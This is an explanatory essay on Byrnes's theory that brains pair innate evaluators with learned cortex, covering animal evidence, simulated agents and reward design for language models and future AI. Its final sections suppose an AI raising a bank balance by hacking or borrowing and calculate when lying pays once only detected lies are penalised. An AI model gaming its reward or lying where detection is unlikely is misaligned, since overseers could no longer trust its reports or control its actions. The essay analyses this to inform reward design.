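| Sweet and bitter (rodents) | Chemicals on the tongue | Medulla and pons | Both | Yes | Rats swallow or reject without it, but mice need it to recognise a taste |
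| Hunger and thirst (mice) | The state of the blood, and signs of food or water | Hypothalamus | Both | Yes, the circuit measures it | Probably helps to predict food |
| Company (mice) | Soft touch, at least in one strain | Hypothalamus and dorsal raphe | Both | Need grows with time alone | Uncertain |
| Faces and snakes (primates) | Disputed | Perhaps colliculus and pulvinar | Mostly attention, with some avoidance of snakes | Unknown | The adult macaque colliculus needs the visual cortex to respond to sights |
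| A friend's pride (people) | A learned forecast of the friend's feelings | Perhaps hypothalamus | Reward | Depends on arousal | Essential |

The cortex seems to matter more as the thing being judged gets harder to define. But the first four rows come from rodents and the last two from primates, so some of this trend may reflect primates' larger cortex.

### Byrnes's argument

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, a post last revised in January 2026, Byrnes uses the mouse and the overhead shadow as his example. His argument has four steps:

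1. Some situations have to count as good or bad before the animal has experienced them.
2. The genome therefore has to connect something that detects the situation to a response.
3. In a system that learns from scratch, the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will represent the situation, or whether any will.
4. The animal therefore needs a separate detector that doesn't learn from scratch.

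Byrnes compares the visual cortex to a cataloguer that records patterns in its input, and then patterns among those patterns. What the animal happens to see determines which entry, if any, comes to represent expanding dark shapes.

A small artificial network illustrates the third step. Suppose it has a layer of ten units that differ only in their random starting connections, and that after training one of them responds to expanding dark shapes. If we swap that unit with any other, along with its connections, the network behaves exactly as before. The ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways that all work equally well, and which one we get depends on the random start and the training examples. If an engineer had connected unit 7 to an alarm before training, the alarm would have the right input one time in ten. With a million units, the chance would be one in a million, and real networks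 often spread a pattern over many units instead of using just one.

Even a genome of unlimited size couldn't specify which neurons will represent a hawk if that depends on the animal's experience.

### Is the second system a clumsy leftover?

Byrnes is partly replying to the neuroscientist David Linden. According to Byrnes, Linden's book *The Accidental Mind* treats the brain's two systems for processing sensory input as a central example of clumsy design. Evolution can't plan ahead and can only modify what already exists, so an old visual system might remain after a newer one has taken over most of its work.

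Byrnes says he would "absolutely" include both systems if he were building an artificial general intelligence (AGI), because they do different jobs. The innate system handles cues that mattered to many generations of ancestors, such as pain or the taste of nutritious food. The learned system handles cues too specific for evolution to have prepared the animal for, such as the smell of one particular tree.

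His argument explains why an animal benefits from having both systems, not how it came to have them. The colliculus could be both old and useful. We can distinguish the two views by checking whether the older system fades as the newer one improves.

In primate vision, the colliculus does seem to have become somewhat less important, since it gets a much smaller share of the retina's fibres than in rodents and depends on the visual cortex to respond to sights. Linden's view fits this fairly well, but it fits taste and hunger less well, because nothing suggests that the cortex is taking over the jobs of measuring the blood or rejecting poison. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, the 2026 preprint by Fei Chen and Evan Macosko, also cites evidence that the midbrain has gained new types of cell in recent evolutionary time, which probably wouldn't have happened if it were merely a leftover.

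### Which judgements have to be innate?

At least some valence must be built in, because if every value came from an earlier learned value, learning from reward could never begin. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault makes this point in a 2026 essay whose opening appears in Lifeboat Foundation's *Cell types*, and he credits it to Andrew Barto and colleagues. A steak is rewarding because circuits in the brain give positive valence to its fat, salt, savoury taste, warmth and texture. Money gets its value from its connection with things like these.

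This only shows that an animal needs at least one innate judgement. A mouse could in principle start with pain alone and learn to fear whatever comes before pain. But a hawk may kill the mouse the first time they meet, before the mouse can learn to fear it.

Marblestone similarly argues in Asterisk that rewards for survival and reproduction would arrive too late to teach a young animal anything. Evolution has instead supplied rewards for intermediate things, such as food and warmth. He adds play and exploration, which teach skills the animal may not need until much later.

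The first step is therefore well supported for dangers that can kill on a first encounter and for needs that arise at birth. It is less well supported for dangers like snakes, since a young monkey might learn to avoid them by watching older monkeys. An innate fear could still be safer, but the animal might survive without one.

### What inherited maps can and can't do

The third step depends on whether the cortex learns from scratch. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain* offers four lines of evidence: general considerations about how the brain works, data from newborns, the similarity of different parts of the cortex, and "pattern separation", in which a circuit turns similar inputs into very different patterns of activity. If those patterns are arbitrary, whatever receives them has to learn what they mean.

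It is not settled whether the cortex has a universal learning algorithm. Marblestone called it a huge question and said "we don't know" when the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel asked him about the idea.

Even if the cortex learns from scratch, its units aren't interchangeable, unlike the ten in the example. The primary visual cortex has a map of visual space at birth. The taste cortex has regions that produce the right behaviour in mice that have never tasted sweet or bitter. Fibres from the hand area of the motor cortex have to travel a long way to reach the right part of the spinal cord.

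The genome evidently has some way to specify distant targets. Kerstjens and colleagues (2026; abstract in Neuroscience News) suggest that cells inherit information about their position from the cells they descend from. Many accounts of brain development also rely on chemicals that spread through tissue and mark position by their concentration, but these work poorly over long distances. The researchers looked for signs of inherited position information in gene activity across the developing brains of mice and zebrafish. If they are right, distant cells could carry something like addresses.

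An address guides a growing nerve fibre to a neuron's position, which is useful only if that position is related to what the neuron represents. In the primary visual cortex, a neuron's position corresponds to a location in the visual field, so an innate circuit could in principle use this map to detect a dark patch expanding overhead.

Position on the same map doesn't distinguish a hawk from a pigeon. Areas further from the eye do distinguish objects, but what they represent depends much more on experience. A fixed connection from where a face patch usually forms would carry information about faces in most macaques, but about something else in the monkeys raised without seeing faces. Inherited maps could therefore support innate valence for simple features, but largely not for objects.

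### Labels from innate teachers

A learned system could also acquire innate valence indirectly, if an innate signal taught it which patterns matter. Asterisk describes a 2012 computational model of this kind, by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, in which an infant learns to recognise hands and follow other people's gaze. The model starts with an innate cue for one object making another move. The object causing the movement is likely to be a hand, so the cue can label examples from which the system learns what hands look like. An innate face detector directs the system's attention to the eyes. The system then learns to work out where someone is looking by assuming that people tend to look towards hands.

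Once the system has learned to recognise hands, it can do so even when they aren't moving anything. The same could happen with valence. The colliculus might respond to looming shapes while the cortex learns what hawks look like. The learned pattern for a hawk might then trigger fear even when the hawk is perched in a tree.

Byrnes can reply that the labels must come from an innate detector, so the brain still needs one. This is a good reply for the first encounter, but it leaves open whether the brain still needs the innate detector once the learned one works. In an adult, the learned pattern might carry most of the valence, and damage to the innate detector might make little difference.

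Songbirds raise a different problem, because the song they judge to be good is itself learned. Asterisk describes how a young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons signal whether each note is closer to or further from the memorised song. The signal is sharp when the bird practises alone, and the same circuits suppress errors when it sings to a potential mate.

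The genome can't contain a detector for the tutor's song, because the tutor can differ from bird to bird. But it can specify a comparison between the bird's memory of that song and the sound of its own voice, along with a rule that a better match is good. The second step of Byrnes's argument therefore needs to be broadened to include innate circuits that judge how two signals relate without having a detector for the content of either.

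Byrnes uses learned predictors in a similar way to answer the symbol grounding problem. Marblestone thinks the songbird must first have built something like one of these predictors to judge the match, and then used it to train its singing. In both cases, a learned pattern gains valence because the brain has an innate procedure for assigning it.

### An innate circuit that learns

Another objection is that the hypothalamus learns too. Mice that repeatedly win fights become more aggressive. Stagkourakis and colleagues (2020) traced this to long-term potentiation in the hypothalamus (a lasting strengthening of connections between neurons). Aggression is innate, so experience had changed an innate circuit.

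*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* cites this work and argues that such changes differ in kind from learning in the cortex. The preprint compares the hypothalamus to a program with fixed rules and a few variables. Puberty, body fat or dominance can change a variable, and so which drives take priority, but the rules stay the same. Training a neural network, by contrast, adjusts many connections together, and different training could turn the same network into a very large number of different systems.

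Byrnes similarly distinguishes general learning from rules that the genome could contain, such as "if you keep winning fights, become more aggressive". In his view, a connection that gets stronger with each win would be a simple way to implement this rule. He accepts that some cases fall between such rules and general learning.

The distinction works well for aggression, because the connection becomes stronger but its meaning doesn't change, so other innate circuits can still rely on it. The distinction works less well for the rats whose colliculus came to respond more to a flash of light, because the genome is unlikely to contain a rule about flashes.

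Byrnes has suggested learned taste aversion as another possible borderline case, guessing that the brain stores these aversions in the brainstem or hypothalamus. The rats without a forebrain never learned such an aversion, which is evidence against storage in the brainstem, but the hypothalamus remains possible.

This weakens the simple claim that one part of the brain learns and the other doesn't, but it does little to weaken the argument for a separate detector. That argument requires a circuit that works before learning and whose inputs have a fixed meaning. Such a circuit can still become more or less sensitive with experience.

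### Where the amygdala belongs

The amygdala is harder to place. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain* includes it among the parts that learn by defining the cortex, striatum and cerebellum broadly. Others who use Byrnes's division are less definite. Marblestone and the preprint both list the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum as the main parts that learn, but not the amygdala.

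The amygdala takes part in learning, but in mice, part of it also contains circuits for innate reactions to smells. If those circuits themselves produce the judgement that a smell is good or bad, they are doing what Byrnes says a system that learns from scratch can't do.

Byrnes could answer that the amygdala gets these judgements from the hypothalamus or brainstem, perhaps by way of the necklace glomeruli. The genome might also wire smell much as it wires taste. Each type of smell receptor signals to its own places in the olfactory bulb, so fibres could run from particular places there to a particular part of the amygdala without any learning. That part would then have inputs with a fixed meaning, and it wouldn't be learning from scratch.

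There may be no single answer for the whole amygdala, because its parts have different origins. Byrnes notes that only part of it developed from the pallium, which also gave rise to the cortex. His argument allows the boundary to run through the amygdala.

Researchers could expose mice to a predator smell they have never encountered, while silencing the amygdala's inputs from the hypothalamus and brainstem. If the mice still avoided the smell, the judgement would have to come from the amygdala itself or from an earlier stage in the smell pathway. If silencing those inputs removed the avoidance, Byrnes's placement of the judgement in the hypothalamus and brainstem would look much more plausible.

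### "Cannot" or "cannot reliably"?

In a narrow class of cases, a learned perceptual system cannot carry innate valence. If the neurons that represent something depend entirely on experience, a connection formed before that experience can't target them except by luck. For example, the genome can't wire in a response to one's employer.

The cortex as a whole cannot reliably carry innate valence. But some cortical neurons have a roughly fixed meaning because of where they are, and others, such as those in the face patches, usually end up with a predictable one. A built-in connection from these neurons would therefore often convey the right valence.

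Often may not be good enough for an animal that lives among hawks. Suppose a connection from the visual cortex produced the right response in 90% of mice and a dedicated detector did so in 99%. Out of every hundred mice, ten would lack the defence in the first case and only one in the second. If hawks were common, natural selection would strongly favour the detector. (These numbers are invented, and a dedicated detector would have costs of its own.)

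A wrong connection can also do harm. If the neurons at the other end came to represent moving branches, the mouse would run from trees. A connection that was right in a young mouse could become wrong later, because the cortex keeps learning.

The conclusion must also be more about function than location. An animal needs detectors whose meaning doesn't depend on what it has learned. These may be in the retina, colliculus or medulla, but the argument doesn't rule out the cortex. Byrnes is appropriately cautious in his section title, where he claims only that each subsystem "generally" needs its own sensory processor.

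### Two routes for smell in fruit flies

Fruit flies have no cortex, and Byrnes puts their last common ancestor with mammals at about 700 million years ago. If his argument is right, fruit flies should face the same design problem, because they also learn about smells and need to react properly to some of them immediately.

Byrnes points out that smell signals in flies go to both the mushroom body, which learns to associate smells with good and bad outcomes, and the lateral horn, which he treats as part of the fly's innate system. He considers this "beautiful agreement" with the principle that sensory signals should reach both the learning system and the innate one.

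The fly's mushroom body also receives a variety of teaching signals. According to Asterisk, flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which respond to different combinations of internal state and outside cues. Each kind sends its signals to a different compartment of the mushroom body. This arrangement resembles Byrnes's proposal, in which many learned predictors each have their own innate teacher, more closely than a single reward signal would.

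Byrnes also thinks that the mushroom body and the mammalian cortex may descend from the same ancestral structure, which would make the fly weaker evidence for his argument. If both animals inherited the split from a common ancestor, it may have evolved only once and could have lasted for reasons unrelated to the argument. It would be stronger evidence if two very different brains had evolved the split separately, because we would expect that if the problem is a general one.

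The anatomy is limited evidence in either case. Brains send copies of sensory signals to several places for many reasons, and we can't infer the reason for a split pathway from the anatomy alone.

### Why an innate circuit might need its own kind of cell

If innate circuits can't use detectors in the cortex, the genome has to specify each of their detectors separately. Marblestone has argued that this should be visible in the brain's cells, but Patel was puzzled about why each reward function would need a different type of cell. In an essay, Mineault takes up Patel's question and admits that it seems mysterious for a cell type to represent something as abstract as a reward.

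In the Lifeboat Foundation's extract, Mineault approaches the question by asking what a genome can encode and how that relates to the brain's wiring. Genes encode proteins rather than a list of connections, and growing nerve fibres use some of these proteins, found on cell surfaces, to find their partners. If two neighbouring neurons make the same proteins, a growing fibre cannot distinguish them chemically. To connect one to a salt sensor and the other to a water sensor, the developing brain needs some difference between them, and if that difference comes from the genes each uses, they are different cell types.

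Several of the circuits for hunger, thirst and social contact contain neighbouring groups of neurons with opposite effects, such as the AgRP and POMC neurons. In the cortex, neighbouring cells of the same type can have different functions because their connections come from learning rather than the genome.

The first complete atlases of cell types in the mouse brain, which several teams published in 2023, fit this idea. Researchers measured which genes were active in millions of single cells, sorted the cells into thousands of types by their gene activity, and mapped where each type was. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* summarises the atlases as showing the greatest variety of neurons in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum (a group of structures deep in the forebrain). The cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum have far more neurons but repeat much the same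 types from place to place.

### Scaling laws for cell types

Chen and Macosko compare the number of neurons in each region with the number of cell types there. They describe the relationship as a power law:

number of types = c × (number of neurons)ᵏ

Here c is a constant, and the exponent k determines how quickly variety grows with size. They propose that k is below 1 in the parts that learn and above 1 in the parts that steer. With made-up values of 0.2 and 1.2, a region with ten times as many neurons as another of the same kind would have about 1.6 times as many types if it learns and about 16 times as many if it steers.

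The preprint explains the difference by arguing that a bigger cortex can store more by repeating the same small circuit, whereas a new innate behaviour needs its own inputs, outputs and timing. Engineers similarly improve an artificial network by adding units of the same kind. Swallowing, for example, requires a circuit in the medulla to activate dozens of muscles in sequence and coordinate them with breathing, so that food doesn't enter the airway. More copies of that circuit wouldn't help an animal vomit or keep warm.

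Repetition would also explain how the cortex could grow quickly in evolution. In about six million years, the cortex in the human line grew to twice the size of the chimpanzee's, which the preprint attributes to more division of the cells that produce cortical neurons. According to Byrnes, the telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, makes up 87% of brain volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 77% in some parrots, 51% in chickens, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. He takes this to mean that flexible intelligence requires a large learning system.

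The number of cell types depends on how a type is defined, which a review by Zeng describes as challenging. In a LessWrong comment, halvorz, who is sceptical of arguments from genome size, quotes an example in which the genome makes a billion "types" by letting each cell switch 30 genes on or off at random (2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion). Few of those types would have a distinct function. Byrnes's theory requires types with specific evolved roles, and a count of clusters doesn't show how many have such a role.

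Another reason for caution is that many neuron types may be variations on shared designs, so thousands of types needn't require thousands of separate designs. The fly cerebrum contains more than 8,000 kinds of neuron but fewer than 200 "ground plans", or major structural groups, according to the University of Michigan's *How new discoveries about ‘ground plans’ for neurons could simplify brain, behavior*. One set of genes establishes the ground plan, and another produces small differences in shape and connections within it. This doesn't contradict Mineault's point, because a small difference in connections may be all that separates one innate circuit from another.

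Some of the variety in cell types may reflect position rather than function. If Kerstjens and colleagues are right that cells inherit information about where they are, two neurons with the same function might use different genes because they come from different places. An atlas could then count them as two types, which would make the brainstem look more varied than its functions are. The thalamus also fits the theory poorly. It is among the most varied regions, but the preprint doesn't include it in the steering subsystem, and it is best known for passing signals to the cortex.

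The preprint hasn't been peer reviewed, and it isn't an independent confirmation of Byrnes's theory. Chen and Macosko take the division into learning and steering from him, and they thank him in their acknowledgements for inspiring the concept and helping with the writing. They also thank Marblestone, who cites Chen's 2023 atlas as evidence for Byrnes's theory. The atlases are much more independent, since several groups produced them and found the variety in similar places. But the explanation for that variety comes from a small circle of people who have discussed it with one another.

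Closely related species that differ in what they find good or bad could provide a better test. If the theory is right, they should differ more in the cell types of the hypothalamus and brainstem than in those of the cortex. Comparing a species that seeks company with a close relative that avoids it would be more informative than comparing the two species of deer mouse, because both deer mice treat an overhead shadow as a threat.

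## Artificial agents with built-in evaluators

Researchers can give simulated animals new innate judgements and watch how their descendants fare, which is hard to do with mice. They can also run the same world thousands of times with one part changed.

### Creatures that inherit their goals

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether simulated creatures could learn when natural selection was their only feedback. They gave each creature two small neural networks. The evaluation network turns what the creature senses into a single number for how good its situation is. A creature inherits this network and keeps it unchanged for life. The action network turns the same sensory input into a move. It also starts with inherited settings, but it learns to make moves that raise the evaluation more often and moves that lower it less often.

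Creatures whose evaluators lead them to food and away from predators tend to leave more offspring, which inherit their networks with small mutations, so the evaluators evolve without anyone specifying what is good.

The original paper left out many of the settings, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the world and published the code in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their world is a 100-by-100 grid with plants, predators, walls, and trees to hide in. A creature can see four squares in each direction and has a separate input for each kind of object. The input is 1 when the object is on the next square and falls steadily to 0.5 when it is four squares away.

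Suppose a creature inherits a weight of 3 for plants to the north. A plant three squares away gives an input of about 0.67, which adds 2 to the evaluation network's sum. After one step north, the input is about 0.83 and adds 2.5. The evaluation has risen, so the creature becomes more likely to walk towards plants. But eating the plant makes it disappear, which takes 3 off the sum unless another plant is in view. The creature will learn to eat only if its evaluator also puts enough weight on having energy.

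Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together were better than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran each kind of population 4,000 times, stopping a run when every creature had died or after 2,000 steps.

| Population | Mean survival (steps) | Runs that lasted 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 479 |
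| Learning only | 1,015 | 347 |
| Fixed networks, no learning or evolution | 905 | 133 |
| Random movement | 864 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 92 |

Populations that combined learning and evolution again lasted longest, but most of the benefit came from learning. The creatures in the learning-only populations inherited nothing, so their evaluators were presumably random, but these populations lasted almost as long. Perhaps the creatures that happened to have good evaluators outlived the rest. Evolution alone did worse than random movement, possibly because 2,000 steps allowed too few generations for natural selection to have much effect.

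In this world, replacing both networks with short lists of adjustable if-then rules mattered more for survival than whether evolution had shaped the creatures' goals. Populations with these rules lasted 1,277 steps on average with learning and evolution, and 1,149 with learning only.

The simulation shows that an agent can learn from a built-in score, but it also skips the hardest part of the problem that real brains face, which is getting the inputs to that score. Its creatures have an input that means "predator", and the evaluation network can use it from birth. A mouse's brain receives no such input and has to rely on cues such as a dark shape that grows.

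### How an inherited evaluator can decay

Ackley and Littman kept one well-adapted population running far beyond the original time limit. It did well for a very long time and then died out. They attribute its long success to the Baldwin effect, in which natural selection gradually makes a learned behaviour innate. A creature that approaches plants from birth has an advantage over one that has to learn to and may go hungry in the meantime, so over many generations the inherited action network comes to produce behaviour that creatures used to learn.

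They attribute the extinction to what they call shielding. Once creatures approach plants from birth, a mutation that makes the evaluator indifferent or averse to plants does little immediate harm. The good inborn behaviour protects the bad evaluator from natural selection, so harmful mutations can build up in it. A creature with a bad evaluator would presumably unlearn some of its good habits during its life.

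This is one population's history. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo place these effects at more than 3 million steps, and their own runs were far too short to test them. The reasoning is still plausible, and it suggests that an innate evaluator stays accurate only while the animal's survival depends on what the animal learns from it. Mice that run from an overhead disc also learn to avoid the place where they saw it, so their inborn escape response hasn't eliminated the evaluation. Learning which places are dangerous may be useful enough to preserve it.

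Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that an animal's innate "motivation system" has to evolve along with the behaviours it evaluates. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, is concerned that a fixed reward function will limit how well agents can adapt when their environment changes. His simulations test a way for the rewards to keep changing too.

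### Why the best reward can differ from the goal

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) show in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that rewarding an agent only for achieving its designer's goal can be a poor choice. They separate fitness, the designer's measure of how well the agent does over its whole life, from reward, which the agent learns from. The optimal reward function is the one that gives a particular learning agent the highest average fitness across the environments it might be placed in.

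In the main experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid that barriers divide into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water is in another, and their locations vary from one life to the next. Eating relieves hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink, thirst has a 10% chance of returning on each step.

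Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gives a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, thirst lowers the reward by 0.04, although thirst doesn't count towards fitness. Every reward function that outperformed the best fitness-only one also penalised thirst. When the penalty was too large, agents kept themselves free of thirst but didn't eat often enough.

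The penalty makes drinking worthwhile immediately. Without it, the agent could still discover the value of water in principle, because it uses Q-learning, a form of temporal difference learning that stores a value for each action in each situation. With unlimited experience, Q-learning finds the best behaviour for whatever reward it gets. But each trip passes the value back by only one step, so if the water is ten steps from the food, the agent needs about ten successful trips before drinking gains any value. Many trips also fail, because even between neighbouring corners, which are at least five steps apart, an agent that has just drunk has at most a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of arriving before thirst returns.

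The most literal reward function, which gives a positive number for not being hungry and 0 otherwise, did very poorly. Singh and colleagues think this is because it never gives a negative reward. The agent's stored values all start close to 0. If ordinary steps give a small negative reward, each action the agent tries soon looks worse than the ones it hasn't tried, so it explores. Without negative rewards, it has much less reason to try anything new.

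The best reward function therefore makes up for the learner's weaknesses, and a different learner might need a different one. An agent that understood that thirst prevents eating could plan its trips to the water without any penalty. The experiment also separates what evolution can supply from what an individual has to learn. Water helps in every life, so the reward function can include it, but the agent must learn which corner the water is in.

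A second experiment produced something like play. The agent could open two boxes, but food appeared in them only during the second half of its life. The best of 54,000 reward functions made hunger slightly less unpleasant when the agent had just opened a box. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, and when the food arrived they could eat it at almost the full rate. Agents with the best fitness-based reward had to start learning about boxes at that point.

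Singh and colleagues could find these rewards because they had an exact measure of fitness and could simulate entire lives for thousands of candidate rewards. Someone who wants a household robot to be helpful has no exact measure of helpfulness and can't simulate that many lives. The search would find a good reward only if the designer could already measure helpfulness.

Singh and colleagues also distinguish their approach from Ackley and Littman's, whose creatures evolve secondary rewards. A high score for being near a plant predicts food, so the creatures' evaluation network is closer to an innate value function than to a primary reward such as the relief of hunger.

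### Agents that look after a body

In the homeostatic theory of reward, an event is good if it brings the body closer to its set points. Yoshida and colleagues describe simulated agents trained with this reward. The agents had to move to get resources from their surroundings, so they learned to coordinate their whole bodies as a side effect of staying near their set points.

This evaluator is simple because its only inputs are a few internal quantities. It doesn't need to recognise food, since the agent can learn which objects improve its condition. The hypothalamus has a similar advantage when it measures hunger from the blood. Yoshida and colleagues also suggest adding rewards for exploring, which could help an agent find resources it has never encountered.

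The approach is less obviously useful for making an agent do a job. A robot can keep its battery charged and its motors cool without helping anyone, so a designer would need to add rewards for the work itself. Those rewards would probably depend on things outside the robot's body, which are harder to measure.

### LeCun's intrinsic cost

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a design with both kinds of reward in his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Adam Marblestone, writing in Asterisk, thinks the proposal overlaps substantially with Byrnes's picture of the brain.

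LeCun's agent has a learned world model that predicts the outcomes of a series of actions. A cost module scores the predicted outcomes, and the agent chooses the actions with the lowest cost. The module has two parts. The "intrinsic cost" is fixed by the designer and measures immediate discomfort, much like a primary reward with the sign reversed. The trainable critic learns from past experience to predict the intrinsic cost of later situations, so it acts as a value function.

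LeCun suggests that the intrinsic cost could be low when a legged robot is standing up, when the agent has plenty of energy, or when people nearby are happy. A robot can measure the first two with simple sensors. The third is much harder to measure because of the symbol grounding problem, which LeCun's paper leaves largely open.

Work since then has concentrated on the world model. LeCun's design for it, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, predicts future states in an abstract form rather than pixel by pixel (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, *NeuroAI and Beyond*, 2026). Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned such a model from video and used it to control robot arms. A person gives the robot a picture of the desired result. The robot compares possible actions and picks those whose predicted outcome is closest to the picture, measured in the model's learned representation.

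That is very different from a set of built-in drives, because a person has to supply a new goal for each task. It is more like how a songbird judges its own song, where only the rule for comparing is fixed.

### How language models get their rewards

Large language models spend most of their training learning to predict text, which requires no judgement of what is good. In Byrnes's account, the sensory cortex learns in a similar way. Developers usually introduce reward later, when they train the model to give better answers, and they have two main ways of producing it.

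One is a reward model. Developers show people pairs of answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then train a neural network to give each answer a score, r, that fits these choices:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If answer A scores 2 points higher than answer B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A about 88% of the time. Training then adjusts the language model to write answers that score highly. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, another language model makes some of the comparisons by following a list of written principles.

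The other way is to use an automatic checker. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a short program can compare the model's final answer with the correct one. For code, the checker can run the model's program against a set of tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied on checks like these to train R1-Zero, which it released in January 2025. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model partly because the language model might learn to exploit one. Many developers use checkers where answers are easy to verify and learned judges elsewhere.

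The table compares these evaluators with the others on three features of an innate evaluator: it stays fixed while the agent learns, it is simple, and it is outside the part that learns.

| Evaluator | Fixed? | Simple? | Outside the learner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited evaluation network | Yes, within a lifetime | Yes | Yes |
| Reward for hunger and thirst | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Homeostatic reward | Yes | Yes | Yes |
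| Match to a goal picture | The rule is, but the goal changes | Only the rule | Partly |
| Reward model or AI judge | Until developers retrain it | No | Yes, but often built from a similar model |
| Automatic checker | Yes, for each task | Usually | Yes |

Among the methods for training language models, automatic checkers come closest to a built-in evaluator. As with the rule that determines whether AlphaZero has won, what counts as a correct answer doesn't change as the model learns. But each problem needs its own answer or tests, whereas an animal can use one innate circuit for bitterness on every food it tastes. Checkers also work only where someone can specify success exactly, which rules out most of what people ask language models to do.

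A reward model is more like one of Byrnes's learned predictors, because it forecasts how a person would react. But innate circuits can overrule and correct a learned predictor, whereas during this stage of a language model's training, the reward model's forecast is usually the reward itself. People don't read most of the answers, so a mistake can go uncorrected until developers collect new comparisons.

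Learned judges have the advantage that developers can instruct them in words, which evolution could not do with innate evaluators. A developer can write "prefer the more honest answer", and a language model that has learned what those words mean can apply the instruction to an answer nobody anticipated. This avoids the symbol grounding problem, but only by relying on the model's learned understanding of honesty, which may be wrong. An innate evaluator doesn't need such an understanding because it responds to things like sweetness, which it can detect without learning.

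Innate evaluators also keep working throughout an animal's life. A mouse that moves to a new field still has the circuits it used to learn what to avoid in the old one. By contrast, developers generally freeze a language model when its training ends, as Zador and colleagues point out. The model can apologise when a user points out a mistake, but it doesn't learn from the mistake as an embarrassed person might.

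## What this means for the reward functions of capable AI

Byrnes is less concerned with today's language models than with future agents that would learn mainly from reward. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he argues that developers may reach artificial general intelligence with such agents, and that hardly anyone is working out what to reward them for.

The reward function is a very small part of an agent's code but largely determines what the agent tries to do, as in the example of swapping AlphaZero's rewards. Yet Byrnes estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning has only a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be, and the rest is about how to maximise it. He sees the same imbalance among neuroscientists interested in AI, who mostly study how the cortex and striatum learn from reward. Other neuroscientists study where reward comes from,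 for example in work on hunger and thirst, but few of them are trying to help design AI.

Byrnes finds some hope in human kindness. The human reward function sometimes leads to compassion and respect for norms, so at least one reward function can produce an agent that cares about others. But this evidence comes from a single species. People grow up slowly, in human bodies, among others about as powerful as they are, and their drives also lead to cruelty. Byrnes accepts that an AI with copied human drives might turn out very differently, so he wants to understand the drives before deciding which to adapt.

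A better reward function wouldn't necessarily make an AI more capable. Byrnes notes that a person can learn to drive with about 30 hours of practice, while self-driving cars took dozens of experts 15 years and $5 billion. Readers replied that evolution had already prepared people to see and move, and that people have spent more than a century adapting roads to human drivers. Byrnes answered that he doesn't attribute the difference to the human reward function. He thinks a fairly simple reward function could train an AI far more capable than any person. If so, developers could build a very capable AI without working out how to make it kind.

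### Three kinds of drive

Byrnes sorts the drives that designers might build into an AI by whether intelligence needs them and whether people have them.

| Kind of drive | Examples | Would a capable AI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for intelligence | Curiosity, and perhaps an urge to attend to people and language | Yes, at least early in training |
| Otherwise human | Compassion, guilt, hunger, disgust, fear of spiders | Only if developers work out how it operates and choose to include it |
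| New to the world | Raising a company's bank balance, inventing a better solar cell | Probably, because it is the obvious thing to write |

An agent that knows nothing has little reason to explore, so Byrnes expects it to need a curiosity drive at first. Later it may look for information because it has learned that information is useful, and designers could then switch the drive off. Curiosity might also need direction, because an agent that liked only finding patterns could spend all its time on the shapes of clouds and never take an interest in people.

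Byrnes doesn't think intelligence needs compassion or guilt. His evidence is that people he calls high-functioning sociopaths can carry out elaborate plans and correctly answer questions about ethics, but aren't motivated by ethics. This is good evidence that an intelligent agent needn't be kind, but weaker evidence that intelligence could develop with no social drives at all, because even these people, as he describes them, are more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys.

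Byrnes worries most about the new drives. A developer who wants an AI to make money will probably reward it for raising a bank balance, and he expects this to work for a while. But once the AI is capable enough, it might find that it can raise the balance by borrowing money or hacking into the bank's website. A drive to do whatever a supervisor wants sounds safer, but nobody knows how to write one. Byrnes thinks safe new drives may well exist. He expects developers to combine curiosity with whatever drive suits the job, and to leave out compassion because they don't know how to include it.

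### Punishing lies and punishing getting caught

Suppose a developer gives an AI a negative reward for lying. The reward function can respond only to the lies it detects, so in practice it punishes the AI for getting caught. How much this matters depends on the chance of detection. If a lie gains the agent g, the penalty is P, and the chance of detection is q, the average reward for lying is:

g − q × P

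If a lie gains the agent a reward of g = 1 and detection brings a penalty of P = 10, a lie that the evaluator would detect half the time has an average reward of −4, so the agent does better to be honest. A lie with a 5% chance of detection has an average reward of +0.5. Raising the penalty to 100 makes that lie a bad choice too, but a lie with a 0.5% chance of detection still has an average reward of +0.5. No penalty deters a lie that the evaluator can't detect at all. An agent that learns to tell these situations apart will lie when detection is unlikely enough and otherwise be honest.

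Innate evaluators have the same limitation. A mouse's bitter receptors can't detect a tasteless poison, however strongly the mouse dislikes bitterness. Unlike the poison, a capable agent might look for gaps in what its evaluator can detect.

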